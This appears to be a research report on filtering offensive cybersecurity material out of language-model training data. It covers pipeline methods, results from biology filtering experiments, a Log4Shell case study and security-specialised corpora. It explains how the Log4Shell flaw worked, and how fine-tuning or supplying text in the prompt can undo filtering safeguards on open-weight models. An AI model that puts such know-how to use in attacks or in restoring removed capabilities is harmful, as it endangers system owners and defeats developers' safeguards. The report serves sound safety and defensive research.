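# Filtering Offensive Cybersecurity Material from Language Model Training Data

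## What a cyber filter would remove, and how it works

Data filtering means keeping chosen material out of the text and code from which a language model learns. Language models are programs that learn to predict text and, with further training, answer questions, write code and operate other software. Developers have long filtered their data to remove junk and abusive content. More recently, researchers have built filters that keep out whole areas of dangerous knowledge, mostly about biological and chemical weapons. A cyber filter would do the same for offensive security material: attack code, accounts of how people found and used software flaws, and techniques for breaking into networks. Two Chinese developers announced cuts of this sort in autumn 2026, first Moonshot AI for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, and then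 Tencent.

The trouble is that people who defend computers read the same material as people who attack them, and ordinary programmers learn much of it too.

### One flaw and the documents around it

Suppose that many small online bookshops run the same shopping-basket program, and that the program accepts a quantity of minus one. A customer who orders one book at £20 and "minus one" copies of a book at £18 gets a bill for £2. This is a vulnerability: a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Whoever notices it might send the programmers the two lines of input and a picture of the £2 bill. That is a proof of concept (PoC), a minimal demonstration that a vulnerability is real, which may or may not be usable as an attack. An exploit is code or input that uses the vulnerability to gain an effect. Here it could be a script that places such orders at every shop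 running the program and has the books posted. (In serious cases the effect is running commands on somebody else's computer.)

More documents about the flaw follow. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities adds a CVE entry, which gives the flaw a number and a short description. The finder publishes a writeup explaining how they found the flaw and how to trigger it. The programmers release a patch, one added line that rejects any quantity below one, and anyone who compares the old and new versions can work out what was wrong. A security company sends its clients a detection rule, a machine-readable pattern that flags signs of an attack, in this case any order line with a negative number. A programming course uses the story in its chapter on checking user input.

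It is not obvious where a filter should cut. The filter should probably remove the script, but the PoC is the core of the script, the writeup explains the PoC, and the patch and the detection rule both show where the flaw is. Even a model trained only on the programming course would know the basic idea. A filter that removed everything mentioning the flaw would leave a model unable to tell a bookshop owner whether her basket program needs an update.

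### Where a model learns security

Security material can reach a model at four points, and a filter can do something at three of them.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and code gathered mostly from the web. In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-documented filtering experiment in the open literature, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). No one can read that much text, so the filter has to be automatic.

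Mid-training comes after pretraining and before the developer tunes the model for use. It uses a smaller, selected corpus, which in the same experiment held 50 billion tokens and had a larger share of instructive, specialist and technical text. A filter works the same way here as in pretraining.

Many developers then have the model practise in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are automatically scored tasks that the model learns by trial and error. There may be no document to delete at this stage, so the developer has to drop tasks instead. Security suits this format well. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the organisers hide a string on a target machine, and producing the string proves that someone broke in, so no human judge is needed. An attack also needs little beyond a laptop, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives as a reason why offensive cyber skills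 are easier to train by RL. Developers can include such tasks without noticing. Moonshot found cyber content and vulnerability-research tasks in both its mid-training corpora and its RL environments, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

The fourth point is retrieval, when a model in use reads a web page or file that someone has given it. Training filters can't block this material. A developer who hosts the model can block pages or monitor what users ask, but a developer who has released an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and train further) can do neither.

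### The pipeline

Building a filter starts with deciding what it should remove. O'Brien and colleagues took their target from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but not dangerous in itself. The question set comes with 24,453 scientific documents on the sensitive topics. The researchers say they did not try to settle where the line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge should be.

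The next step is a keyword list. The team had a language model extract key terms from those documents, which produced about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a plainer account of the work by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led it. Any document with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the corpus without further checks, and 91.58% of the pretraining documents passed this way. Because this is only string matching, it takes little compute, even over more than 400 million documents. Keyword matching is good at removing specific facts and events, but abstract concepts need a trained model, as *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of such methods for censorship, points out. This matters for cyber because a keyword list would have to include words like "payload" and "overflow", which are also common in programming manuals.

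A classifier, a small model trained on documents that belong to the target and documents that don't, then gives each document the list has caught a probability of belonging to the target. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents, and running it used about 0.83% of the computation that went into training the language model. Anthropic's more thorough comparison, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), tested six methods of filtering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons material, from matching names to having a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apply a written definition of harm. Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged.) Running Sonnet over a whole corpus would have taken far too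 much computation, so the filter used a much smaller model with an F1 of 0.94.

The classifier scores came from tests on documents written by language models. When Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second check on real pretraining text, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without a filter. They suspect that the synthetic documents were too unlike real ones. A high accuracy figure for a cyber classifier may be misleading for the same reason if it comes from tests on synthetic documents.

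The filter removes any document whose estimated probability of being harmful is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful documents, but also more harmless ones. In Anthropic's experiment, an aggressive threshold did the most damage to ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the material being filtered. The subject closest to hacking is programming, so a cyber filter may do the most damage there.

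Filtering usually deletes whole documents, and the lost text has to be replaced, because a model trained on less data would be worse for reasons unrelated to the subject removed. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so that both models got the same number of examples. In one version of their mid-training filter, O'Brien and colleagues put back documents that the keyword list had caught but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant.

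The last step is to train a model from scratch on the filtered corpus, and an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered one for comparison. The filtering took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors. Training is the main expense, and a developer who later finds that the filter was too weak or too strong has to pay for it again. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" partly for this reason, since each training run produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, and a version for vetted users requires a second run.

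### What happened in biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of the listed terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. A weaker version filtered the pretraining documents the same way but had the classifier review the mid-training documents, and it removed only 4.96% of those. Both versions therefore filtered the pretraining documents by keywords alone, which must have removed plenty of harmless biology.

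The unfiltered model answered about 50% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. That score overstates what it knew, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore built two harder tests. One left out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other showed no options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. Filtered models scored close to chance, and at chance on the version without options. On general tests of school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, they did about as well as the unfiltered model, though EleutherAI reports a slight loss on academic questions for the strong filter.

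Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on texts they choose, and earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology material they had tried to keep out. The models' scores rose but stayed clearly below those of the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts how an already trained model handles a topic, failed even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text.

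The team makes two large qualifications. First, the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and somebody who can run 100 steps can run many thousands. The team thinks the obstacle for an attacker would be finding good training material, as making the WMDP datasets cost over $200,000. Second, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the team gave them the relevant abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defenses the team tried withstood an attacker who combined the abstract with fine-tuning.

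Anthropic's own result was smaller. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues chose (0.939), accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model went from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, which is the "33% relative" reduction in their summary. They found no significant drop in prose, code or general knowledge, though mathematics was noisier. The model knew little about the subject even without filtering, so it is hard to say how well the filter would work on a much more capable one. The team also did not test whether fine-tuning would undo the effect. The unchanged code score is weak evidence about a cyber filter, since there is no particular reason for a filter aimed at chemical and biological weapons to remove code.

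Still, a crude keyword list removed nearly a tenth of the data, and the models lost little besides the targeted knowledge. EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much. Outsiders cannot easily check this against commercial practice. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the data for its 2025 open-weight model. But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that their method could apply to other subjects, and cyber is an obvious one to consider.

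### Why cyber may be harder

The case against a cyber filter has four premises, which come from different people and are not equally strong.

The basic difficulty in filtering is that attackers and defenders use the same documents. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders earlier or better access to AI, pairs offensive capabilities with defensive ones, and some of the pairs are worded almost identically. Both sides need to "design, develop, deploy, and automate cybersecurity-specific software", and only the purpose differs. Penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, uses the same methods as breaking into it illegally. Biology has the same problem, and Anthropic gives the example of virology, which helps with vaccines as well as pathogens. But relatively few people need advanced virology, while every organisation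 that runs software needs someone who understands how it breaks.

Public security material is also plentiful. *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a language model specialised in security, describes a collection of 28,637 samples (about 150 million tokens) from public sources such as penetration-testing writeups, hacking tutorials and reference manuals, plus about 459,000 further documents with some 700 million tokens. Together these contain nearly three times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their own filtered models. Much of it is harmless, so the comparison is rough. But the protection in *Deep Ignorance* depended partly on attackers having trouble finding good training data, and they would have much less trouble in security.

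The third premise is that hacking ability follows largely from programming ability, so a model could learn to hack even if every writeup were removed from its training data. For example, a programmer who has learned to check what happens when a customer types minus one would find the bookshop's flaw. If true, this premise would weaken the case for filtering the most. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is "precise in nature and arises only from a small subset of training documents", but not for tendencies such as toxic language. Part of hacking seems to fit the first description, such as knowing which version of a program has which flaw, and part does not. Anthropic raises the more general worry that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, but it presents this as an open problem and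 does not claim to have shown it for security.

Finally, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that developers have independent economic reasons to make models better at coding. A filter that weakened coding ability would lose a developer sales, while one that didn't might preserve the skills used in hacking. This doesn't rule out filtering, but it means developers will accept very little collateral damage, less than they might in a field like virology.

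Some researchers think that more precise filters could avoid the first of these problems. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve. They either left the flagged tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, this did less harm to biology than deleting documents. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. A token filter could remove the minus-one trick from a web-programming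 tutorial and keep the rest of the page.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on cybersecurity text in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four sensitive domains, including cybersecurity. Filtering was the baseline for their own method, which steers what a model learns from each domain into a compartment that the developer can delete. Both methods removed most of the ability in the sensitive domains, averaged over the configurations they tried, while keeping general performance close to that of a model trained on everything. Both also held up well to fine-tuning. These results are encouraging, but the security text was already labelled, and labelling it is the hard part. When the researchers removed half of the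 labels, filtering did much worse than their method. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, and a model can get worse at predicting the next word of a hacking tutorial while still being able to find a software vulnerability.

O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models, even though attackers can still fine-tune these models or supply the missing text in the prompt. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

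### Three questions for any cyber filter

A filter would have to tell offensive material apart from the rest automatically and on real documents, including patches that reveal a flaw and tutorials with one dangerous paragraph. A security expert's ability to sort ten examples by hand doesn't show that a filter can do this.

Removing offensive cybersecurity material can make a model worse at defensive work, such as patching, writing detection rules and penetration testing, or at programming in general. A standard coding test may detect neither loss. O'Brien and colleagues concede that removing so much data may change a model in ways that ordinary benchmarks miss. A fair test compares the filtered model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data.

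How much a filter would deny attackers depends on counterfactual availability, meaning how easily they could get the same material elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues make the related point that when a model can look something up with a search tool, so can the person using it, and the model adds little. This argument applies better to facts than to labour. Vulnerability reproduction, which means constructing an input that triggers a known flaw, often takes little more than the public description and some patience. Exploit development, which means turning a flaw that can be triggered into access to or control over the target, takes skill and time. A model that does it saves the attacker both, however many writeups are online.

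## Log4Shell: the documents one vulnerability leaves behind

The bookshop flaw is imaginary, but real flaws leave the same kinds of document, and Log4Shell left more than most. The name refers to CVE-2021-44228, a vulnerability in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. Programmers had built it into thousands of other packages, and it had 28.6 million downloads in three months of 2021, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). (The Board was a panel that the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, and this was its first case.)

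A program's records often contain text from outsiders, such as whatever somebody typed into a login form. Log4j also has a feature called the lookup, which replaces a placeholder written by the programmer with a value such as the date or the current user's name. One kind of lookup gets its value through the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which lets a Java program fetch data and objects by name, sometimes from a server elsewhere on the network. The vulnerable versions of Log4j acted on placeholders in the recorded text as well as in the programmer's own settings. A visitor could therefore type a placeholder instead of a name and make the program contact a server the visitor chose and run code from it. *CVE-2021-44228* (Goers, 2021), the public announcement of the flaw, describes it in two sentences. Government analysts scored its severity 10.0 out of 10 because the attack was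 simple and needed neither an account nor any action by a user.

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw, with a PoC, on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. Apache's developers worked on the fix in public from 29 November and added it to the code on 5 December. On 9 December a security company posted a redacted screenshot of an exploit on WeChat, and somebody tweeted a link to a PoC on GitHub. Help Net Security's *The Log4j debacle showed again that public disclosure of 0-days only helps* (2022) reports that both the tweet and the PoC later disappeared, but others took their place. Cloudflare's *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure* puts the first attack nine minutes after public disclosure. Apache released the fixed version on 10 December.

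### Ten kinds of document

The table sorts the public material by type. The last column lists the people who could still do their work without that type of document, assuming they had the other types.

| Document | What an attacker learns | What a defender learns | Who could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library manual | That a placeholder can fetch objects by name, and when a name may point outside the program | How to use the feature and how to switch it off | Attackers, once a PoC is public |
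| Patch commit | Which restrictions were missing | Whether the fix is complete and what it might break | Attackers, once a PoC is public |
| CVE entry | The kind of flaw and the affected versions | Which installations need an update | Attackers |
| Government advisory | Where unpatched copies are likely to be | What to list, isolate, patch and check | Attackers |
| Researcher's writeup | The steps from recorded text to running code, and sometimes a gap in the fix | The same steps, and so the places to interrupt them | Skilled attackers; administrators who only install updates |
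| PoC repository | A working trigger, sometimes with the server that supplies the code | Material for testing systems and detection rules | Skilled attackers; administrators who only install updates |
| Scanner template | How to pick out vulnerable machines in bulk | The same, on the defender's own network | Attackers who write their own scanners |
| Detection rule | Which disguises defenders already look for | Signs of an attack in logs or network traffic | Most attackers |
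| Malware report | What other intruders installed, and how investigators noticed | Files, addresses and behaviour to search for | Most attackers |
| Training exercise | Practice in the whole attack | The same practice on a lawful target | Experienced people on both sides |

An attacker who only wants to use the flaw needs a PoC and can ignore the other nine types of document. Defenders need more of them, because they divide the work and each use different documents. The administrator of a small company can manage with the CVE entry and the advisory, but whoever wrote the advisory had to understand the attack.

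The types also overlap. A writeup may contain a PoC, and a detection rule may link to one. In *Log4Shell explained*, published by the security company Sophos, Ducklin promises not to show how to build a working exploit, then offers "simple educational code" that lets readers see the flaw for themselves. The article is part writeup and part training exercise, so someone labeling it for a filter could reasonably choose either.

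### Three jobs that need attack knowledge

Penetration testers have the most obvious need. In *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in four other countries told organisations to find every copy of Log4j, patch it, and then scan the patched machines again with more than one method. The tools they listed included callback tests, in which the tester submits a placeholder that points to an address the tester monitors. If the server contacts that address, the placeholder has worked. This is vulnerability reproduction without exploit development. Nothing hostile runs, but the tester has to send the same kind of input as an attacker would. A tester whose client wants to know how far an intruder could have got needs to go beyond this test.

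Defenders also need to know how attackers behave. According to CISA, attackers were patching the machines they had broken into in order to keep control of them, and a scan would report such a machine as safe. CISA's advisory therefore asks organisations to record which machines they have patched themselves, since a machine someone else patched may be under an intruder's control.

Detection engineers write rules that flag attacks, and often label them with names and numbers from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques. Log4Shell belongs under T1190, "Exploit Public-Facing Application". Roth (2021) published a rule with that label, *Log4j RCE CVE-2021-44228 Generic*, on 10 December, the day of Apache's release. He wrote it in Sigma, an open format for rules that search log files, and writing it required considerable knowledge of the attack.

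The rule is mostly a list of 23 short pieces of text, and it raises an alert if any of them appears in a web server's log. Eight are the plain opening of a hostile placeholder, one for each network protocol it might use. Five more are that opening in percent-encoding, which web addresses use for special characters, and two of those are encoded more than once. Most of the remaining ten disguise the suspicious word by using Log4j's own lookups to assemble it from pieces, so the whole word never appears in the log. Someone who had read only the CVE entry might have thought of the plain form, but to list the disguises, Roth had to know how Log4j expands one placeholder inside another and what attackers were sending. His references include a GitHub repository with a proof of concept.

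A rule that matched only the plain form would have failed quickly. Cloudflare saw attackers move from simple strings to mass attempts to evade simple blocking filters. Radiflow's network traffic rule, *SERVER-OTHER Apache Log4j logging remote code execution attempt*, covers just one disguised form and has to allow for several encodings of the same few characters. CISA warned readers not to rely on any single detection method because attackers could obscure the attack in many ways.

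Roth also had to know what a harmless probe looks like. His rule ignores two strings that identify Nessus, a commercial scanner, and lists vulnerability scanning as the expected cause of false alarms. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, defenders at the time found it hard to tell harmless probes from attacks. One security company attributed a large share of the early attempts to known researchers and vendors, while another company, Akamai, attributed 57% of the first week's activity to known malicious actors.

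Malware analysts start work after an attack has succeeded and left a program behind. They take the program apart, work out what it does and tell investigators what to search for, often in YARA rules, which describe suspicious files much as Sigma rules describe suspicious log lines. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists what intruders installed through Log4Shell: cryptocurrency miners, several kinds of ransomware, the Mirai botnet and, according to the security company Check Point, a state-backed group's toolkit. To understand such programs, analysts have to read attack code, which its writers have often tried to make unreadable.

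Interpreting the conclusions in these documents also takes expertise. CISA pointed to a shared list of suspicious addresses and files, but the list's compilers had only low to medium confidence in the entries and advised against blocking them automatically. CISA also told organisations to inspect configuration changes made since 1 December 2021, a date based on when attackers first tried the flaw. A model trained without this material would be a poor assistant for this work, though a defender could make up some of the loss by giving it the reports.

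### Three imaginary filters

A developer who wanted to keep Log4Shell out of a model's training data could remove documents by topic, by the author's stated intent, or by whether they contain runnable attack code. These filters are hypothetical, and the sorting below assumes that each works perfectly, which no automatic classifier would.

| Filter | Removes | Leaves | Which job suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
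| By topic: anything about software flaws or attacks | CVE entry, advisory, writeup, PoC, scanner template, detection rule, malware report, exercise | Manual; patch commit, if its text doesn't mention a flaw | All three, and also the administrator who needs to know what to update |
| By stated intent: anything that announces a wish to break in illegally | Criminals' own posts and tools, perhaps a boastful PoC | Nearly everything in the set | Malware analysis, slightly |
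| By runnable attack code | PoC, scanner template, exercise, the code in a writeup; the detection rule too, if attack strings count as code | Manual, patch commit, CVE entry, advisory, most malware reports | Penetration testing most; detection engineering if the rules go |

A CVE number is a good keyword for a topic filter because it hardly ever occurs by accident, but some of the most informative documents don't contain it. The filter would remove the version of the fix kept by the Linux distribution openSUSE, which is titled *File CVE-2021-44228.patch of Package log4j.22170*. It would keep Apache's original, which makes essentially the same change under the title "Restrict LDAP access via JNDI" (LDAP is a protocol for querying directory servers). Goers's public request for the change, *Limit the protocols JNDI can use and restrict LDAP*, proposes limits on the servers and classes that LDAP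 can reach, without mentioning an attack.

Removing the topic would also do the most harm to defenders. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, and the Cyber Safety Review Board expects vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Throughout that time, administrators will have reason to ask a model whether their software is affected. The developer could let the model search for the advisory, but an attacker could use the same search to find a PoC.

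Filtering by intent removes very little, including very little that defenders need. Publishing a PoC is a normal part of security research, and authors commonly describe theirs as educational or as an aid to testing. Some are sincere, but an author who isn't can easily write the same thing, and the description doesn't change the code. A cruder filter that matched alarming words would remove too much, including material defenders use. Roth's description of his rule contains the word "exploitation", and any legitimate penetration-testing manual is full of such words.

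The filter for runnable code has more to recommend it, because it leaves the advisories and plain-language explanations and removes the document that an unskilled attacker most needs. With Log4Shell, though, "runnable" is hard to define. The trigger is a line of text that does nothing until a vulnerable program logs it. If the filter treats such text as attack code, it deletes Roth's rule, which contains the openings of many such lines. If it removes only complete programs, the trigger stays in dozens of documents. A code filter would probably work better on a flaw whose exploit is a long program.

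### Rebuilding the flaw from a manual and a patch

None of the three filters removes the library manual or Apache's patch, and together these are enough for a skilled reader to work out the attack. *Log4j 2 Lookups* (Goers, 2020), the manual page as it stood almost two years before disclosure, explains that Log4j normally adds a prefix to the name in a JNDI lookup, which confines the search to the program's own environment. If the name contains a colon, Log4j adds no prefix. Programmers needed to know this to use the feature. The feature itself was an ordinary request. In 2013 a user of Apache's issue tracker asked for JNDI lookups because he wanted a separate log file for each web application.

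The changes made to Log4j in late 2021 reveal the flaw. One public proposal was titled "Log4j2 no longer formats lookups in messages by default", so a reader can infer that Log4j had been acting on placeholders inside recorded messages. The patch adds lists of allowed hosts, classes and protocols, so before the patch a placeholder could name any host, class or protocol. The reader still needs to know that a Java program can end up running code when it loads an object from a hostile server, but speakers at the Black Hat security conference had already demonstrated that for JNDI in 2016. According to later editions of Apache's manual, the JNDI lookup has been off by default since version 2.17.0 and works only with local names, which confirms the diagnosis.

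The WeChat post of 9 December discussed the release candidate, the trial version that Apache had made public two or three days earlier. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it a reasonable hypothesis that the company behind the post, or somebody connected with it, had found the flaw by reading that version. It couldn't verify this, and the company didn't answer its questions. There is firmer evidence for a related skill, finding weaknesses in a patch by studying it. GitHub Security Lab, a team of researchers, examined the first fixed version and reported on 16 December that attackers could get round its restrictions on hosts and classes. They could get round the host restriction because two parts of Java read the same web address differently, so Log4j could approve one host and then connect to another.

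The reconstruction looks easier in hindsight than it was. Log4j had offered JNDI lookups since 2013, and the Black Hat talk was five years old when the Alibaba engineer wrote to Apache. If the manual alone had been enough, somebody would probably have reported the flaw sooner. The patch narrowed the search from a whole library to a few dozen lines, and people were attacking the flaw within two weeks of the first public proposal for a fix. A model that has seen the patch in training is in a weaker position than those attackers, because it has also seen millions of other patches and has no reason to think of this one. But a user can give it the old and new versions of a program and ask what changed, and whether it finds the flaw then depends on how well it reads code.

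A model developer could try to filter out the patches that fix security flaws. Maintainers often describe these patches blandly, as Apache's did, partly to avoid alerting attackers before the release. The filter would therefore have to recognise a security fix from the code, which is hard enough that a model able to do it would be useful for finding flaws. Models also learn to repair unsafe code from these patches, so a model that had seen thousands of unsafe programs and none of their corrections might well write worse software.

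These filters would barely have hindered attackers exploiting Log4Shell. The trigger was public within days, and a handler at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, described using it as "unbelievably simple". The danger also peaked before any model could have learned about the flaw in training, because developers gather their data months before a model's release. A better argument for filtering is that, although one PoC hardly matters, thousands of them and the writeups that explain them might teach a model how exploits work in general. The history of one flaw isn't enough to tell whether this is true.

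### Cutting passages instead of documents

Many of the Log4Shell documents mix useful and dangerous passages, so a filter that removes only parts of a document looks promising. Token-level filtering does this by labelling each word or piece of a word separately. Rathi and Radford tried it on medicine because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities.

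They first needed labels, since nobody has marked up the web word by word. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and had other models describe the features and pick out the 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They also included neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that the label covered a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It reads the text on both sides of each token because, as they point out, "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

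In ordinary training, a model is penalised for each token by the negative logarithm of the probability it had given that token, and training reduces the total. Rathi and Radford's gentler method, loss masking, cancels the penalty for the flagged tokens:

total penalty = Σₜ mₜ · (−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if the classifier flagged it and 1 otherwise. The flagged tokens stay in the model's input as context for later ones, whereas removal, the harsher method, keeps them out of the input.

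Token filtering consistently outperformed deleting whole documents as the share of filtered text varied from 3% to 50%. On two sets of medical examination questions, the largest filtered models scored near chance. Their biology scores fell slightly, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably change. The two methods differed more on open questions, where a judging model rated the answers of token-filtered models about ten times less correct than those of the unfiltered model. Document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering also resisted further training better than a leading unlearning method, since an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to bring the model back to the unfiltered level.

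The filter could cut only part of some Log4Shell documents. In a long advisory, it could remove the paragraph on how the attack works and keep the pages on finding and patching Log4j.

It would help much less with the documents that the three defensive jobs depend on. If the filter cut the 23 strings from Roth's rule, it would leave a title, an author and a note about false alarms. The lines of the patch that repair the flaw also reveal it. The manual's sentence about the colon is ordinary documentation, and nothing in it would lead a classifier to flag it unless somebody had already connected it with the attack. A classifier can separate medicine from biology by subject, but here the attacker and the defender want the same passage.

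The classifier would probably also make more mistakes. When Rathi and Radford corrupted some of their labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They found that a developer could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, which learns the wanted subjects from whatever text remains, but aggressive filtering made the models worse on every subject. A cyber filter used this way would remove more text, much of it programming text. Their classifier also looks for medical knowledge, which they admit is only a stand-in for the tokens that actually make a model more capable. If hacking skill comes partly from ordinary code, many of the tokens that teach it would not be about hacking.

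Rathi and Radford themselves say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information. They suggest that developers who host their models give the public a filtered version and vetted users a fully capable one. By their measurements, most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could teach the missing material back to the model with fairly little compute, while an attacker would still need a lot. A detection engineer could then ask the full version for help with a rule like Roth's, and the bookshop owner would get the filtered one. A developer who releases open weights can't divide users, because anyone who has the full version can pass it on.

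## Corpora built to teach models security

Several teams have collected security text and trained existing models further on it to build assistants for defenders. They had to pick out security documents from billions of others, which is also the first step in filtering. Their papers therefore help to estimate how much security text the web holds and how well a classifier finds it, and they give some evidence about what a model learns from it.

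Primus (from the security company Trend Micro), Foundation-Sec-8B (from Cisco), and RedSage (from three universities) were trained mainly on documents. In October 2026, the Spanish company Alias Robotics described a fourth model, trained on recorded attempts at security tasks.

### What the teams collected

Two of the teams published counts for each source. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) lists the Trend Micro collection, part of which the company's threat analysts gathered by hand. *RedSage* lists material from sites that its references date to September 2025.

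| Material | Documents | Tokens | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability records | 559,054 | 98.0 million | Primus |
| National Vulnerability Database entries | 194,134 | 60.2 million | RedSage |
| CTF writeups | 596 | 11.0 million | RedSage |
| Hacking tutorials and technique guides | 3,436 | 26.7 million | RedSage |
| Security blogs and news | 2,946 | 9.8 million | Primus |
| Security news | 13,959 | 20.0 million | RedSage |
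| Security companies' websites | 76,919 | 65.8 million | Primus |
| Entries on malware | 7,301 | 1.4 million | Primus |
| Command-line manuals and cheat sheets | 12,943 | 78.9 million | RedSage |

These numbers cover only the material two teams gathered, which is less than what exists. The National Vulnerability Database is the US government's annotated version of the CVE catalogue. The two counts of vulnerability records differ by a factor of almost three, so neither is a reliable count of all such records. The 596 CTF writeups come from a single site and average about 18,500 tokens each, the length of a very long magazine article.

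Neither list has an entry for Exploit-DB (a public archive of exploits), the attack modules in the penetration-testing program Metasploit, or proof-of-concept repositories on GitHub. The closest thing in RedSage is a GitHub collection of example payloads. The malware entries in Primus average 187 tokens, so they are presumably descriptions rather than source code. Both corpora therefore consist mostly of writing about attacks, with little runnable code beyond what the writeups and tutorials quote.

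Much of the material is not about attacks. Command-line documentation makes up more than half of RedSage's curated core, and offensive material (the writeups, tutorials and technique guides) makes up a quarter. Three-quarters of the text that the team added from outside the core is general computing tutorials and internet technical standards. The team evidently thought that a model learning security needed a lot of ordinary computing knowledge.

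### Finding security text on the web

Curated sources contain hundreds of millions of tokens. To get billions, two of the teams searched FineWeb, a cleaned collection of public web pages from 2013 onwards that the AI company Hugging Face publishes.

Yu and colleagues trained a small classifier, using their hand-picked documents as examples of security text and ten times as many random FineWeb pages as examples of other text. The classifier gave every FineWeb text a score between 0 and 1. To choose a threshold, the team sampled 50 texts from each band of scores and asked GPT-4o whether they were about security. GPT-4o said yes for more than 60% of the texts in the higher bands and for fewer than half of those scoring below 0.003. The team set the threshold at 0.003, which kept 15.3 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of FineWeb. A threshold of 0.9 would have kept only 1.21 billion, so estimates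 of how much security text is on the web depend heavily on the threshold.

The RedSage team trained its classifier on 4.62 million posts and papers from Reddit, Stack Exchange and arXiv, with labels taken from forum categories, tags and keywords. On a validation set of web articles, it had a precision of 93.8% (the share of flagged texts that were about security) and a recall of 90.2% (the share of security texts that it flagged). From 17.2 trillion tokens of FineWeb, it kept 89.8 billion. That is 0.52% of the corpus, the figure in the paper's table, though the paper's text gives about 0.77%.

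Cisco's team built its own corpus instead. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) explain that automatic quality filters often classify security text as bad English because it is full of code, abbreviations and broken sentences. FineWeb's language filter would have removed CVE descriptions. The team therefore started a crawler at known security sites and had it follow links only from relevant pages. Selecting every document that contained at least one of about 800 keywords caught most of the relevant documents but also many irrelevant ones. A classifier trained on 26,000 documents labelled by a Google model did much better.

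| Corpus | Searched | Classifier | Rule for keeping text | Tokens kept | Share of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus | FineWeb | TinyBERT | Score of at least 0.003 | 15.3 billion, or 2.57 billion without duplicates | About 0.1% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Its own crawl, 4 TiB | Small transformer, F1 of 0.924 | Yes-or-no label, no threshold given | 5.1 billion after all cleaning | About 0.6%, by file size |
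| RedSage | FineWeb, 17.2 trillion tokens | ModernBERT, F1 of 0.914 | Yes-or-no label, no threshold given | 89.8 billion, later cut to 11.7 billion | 0.52% |

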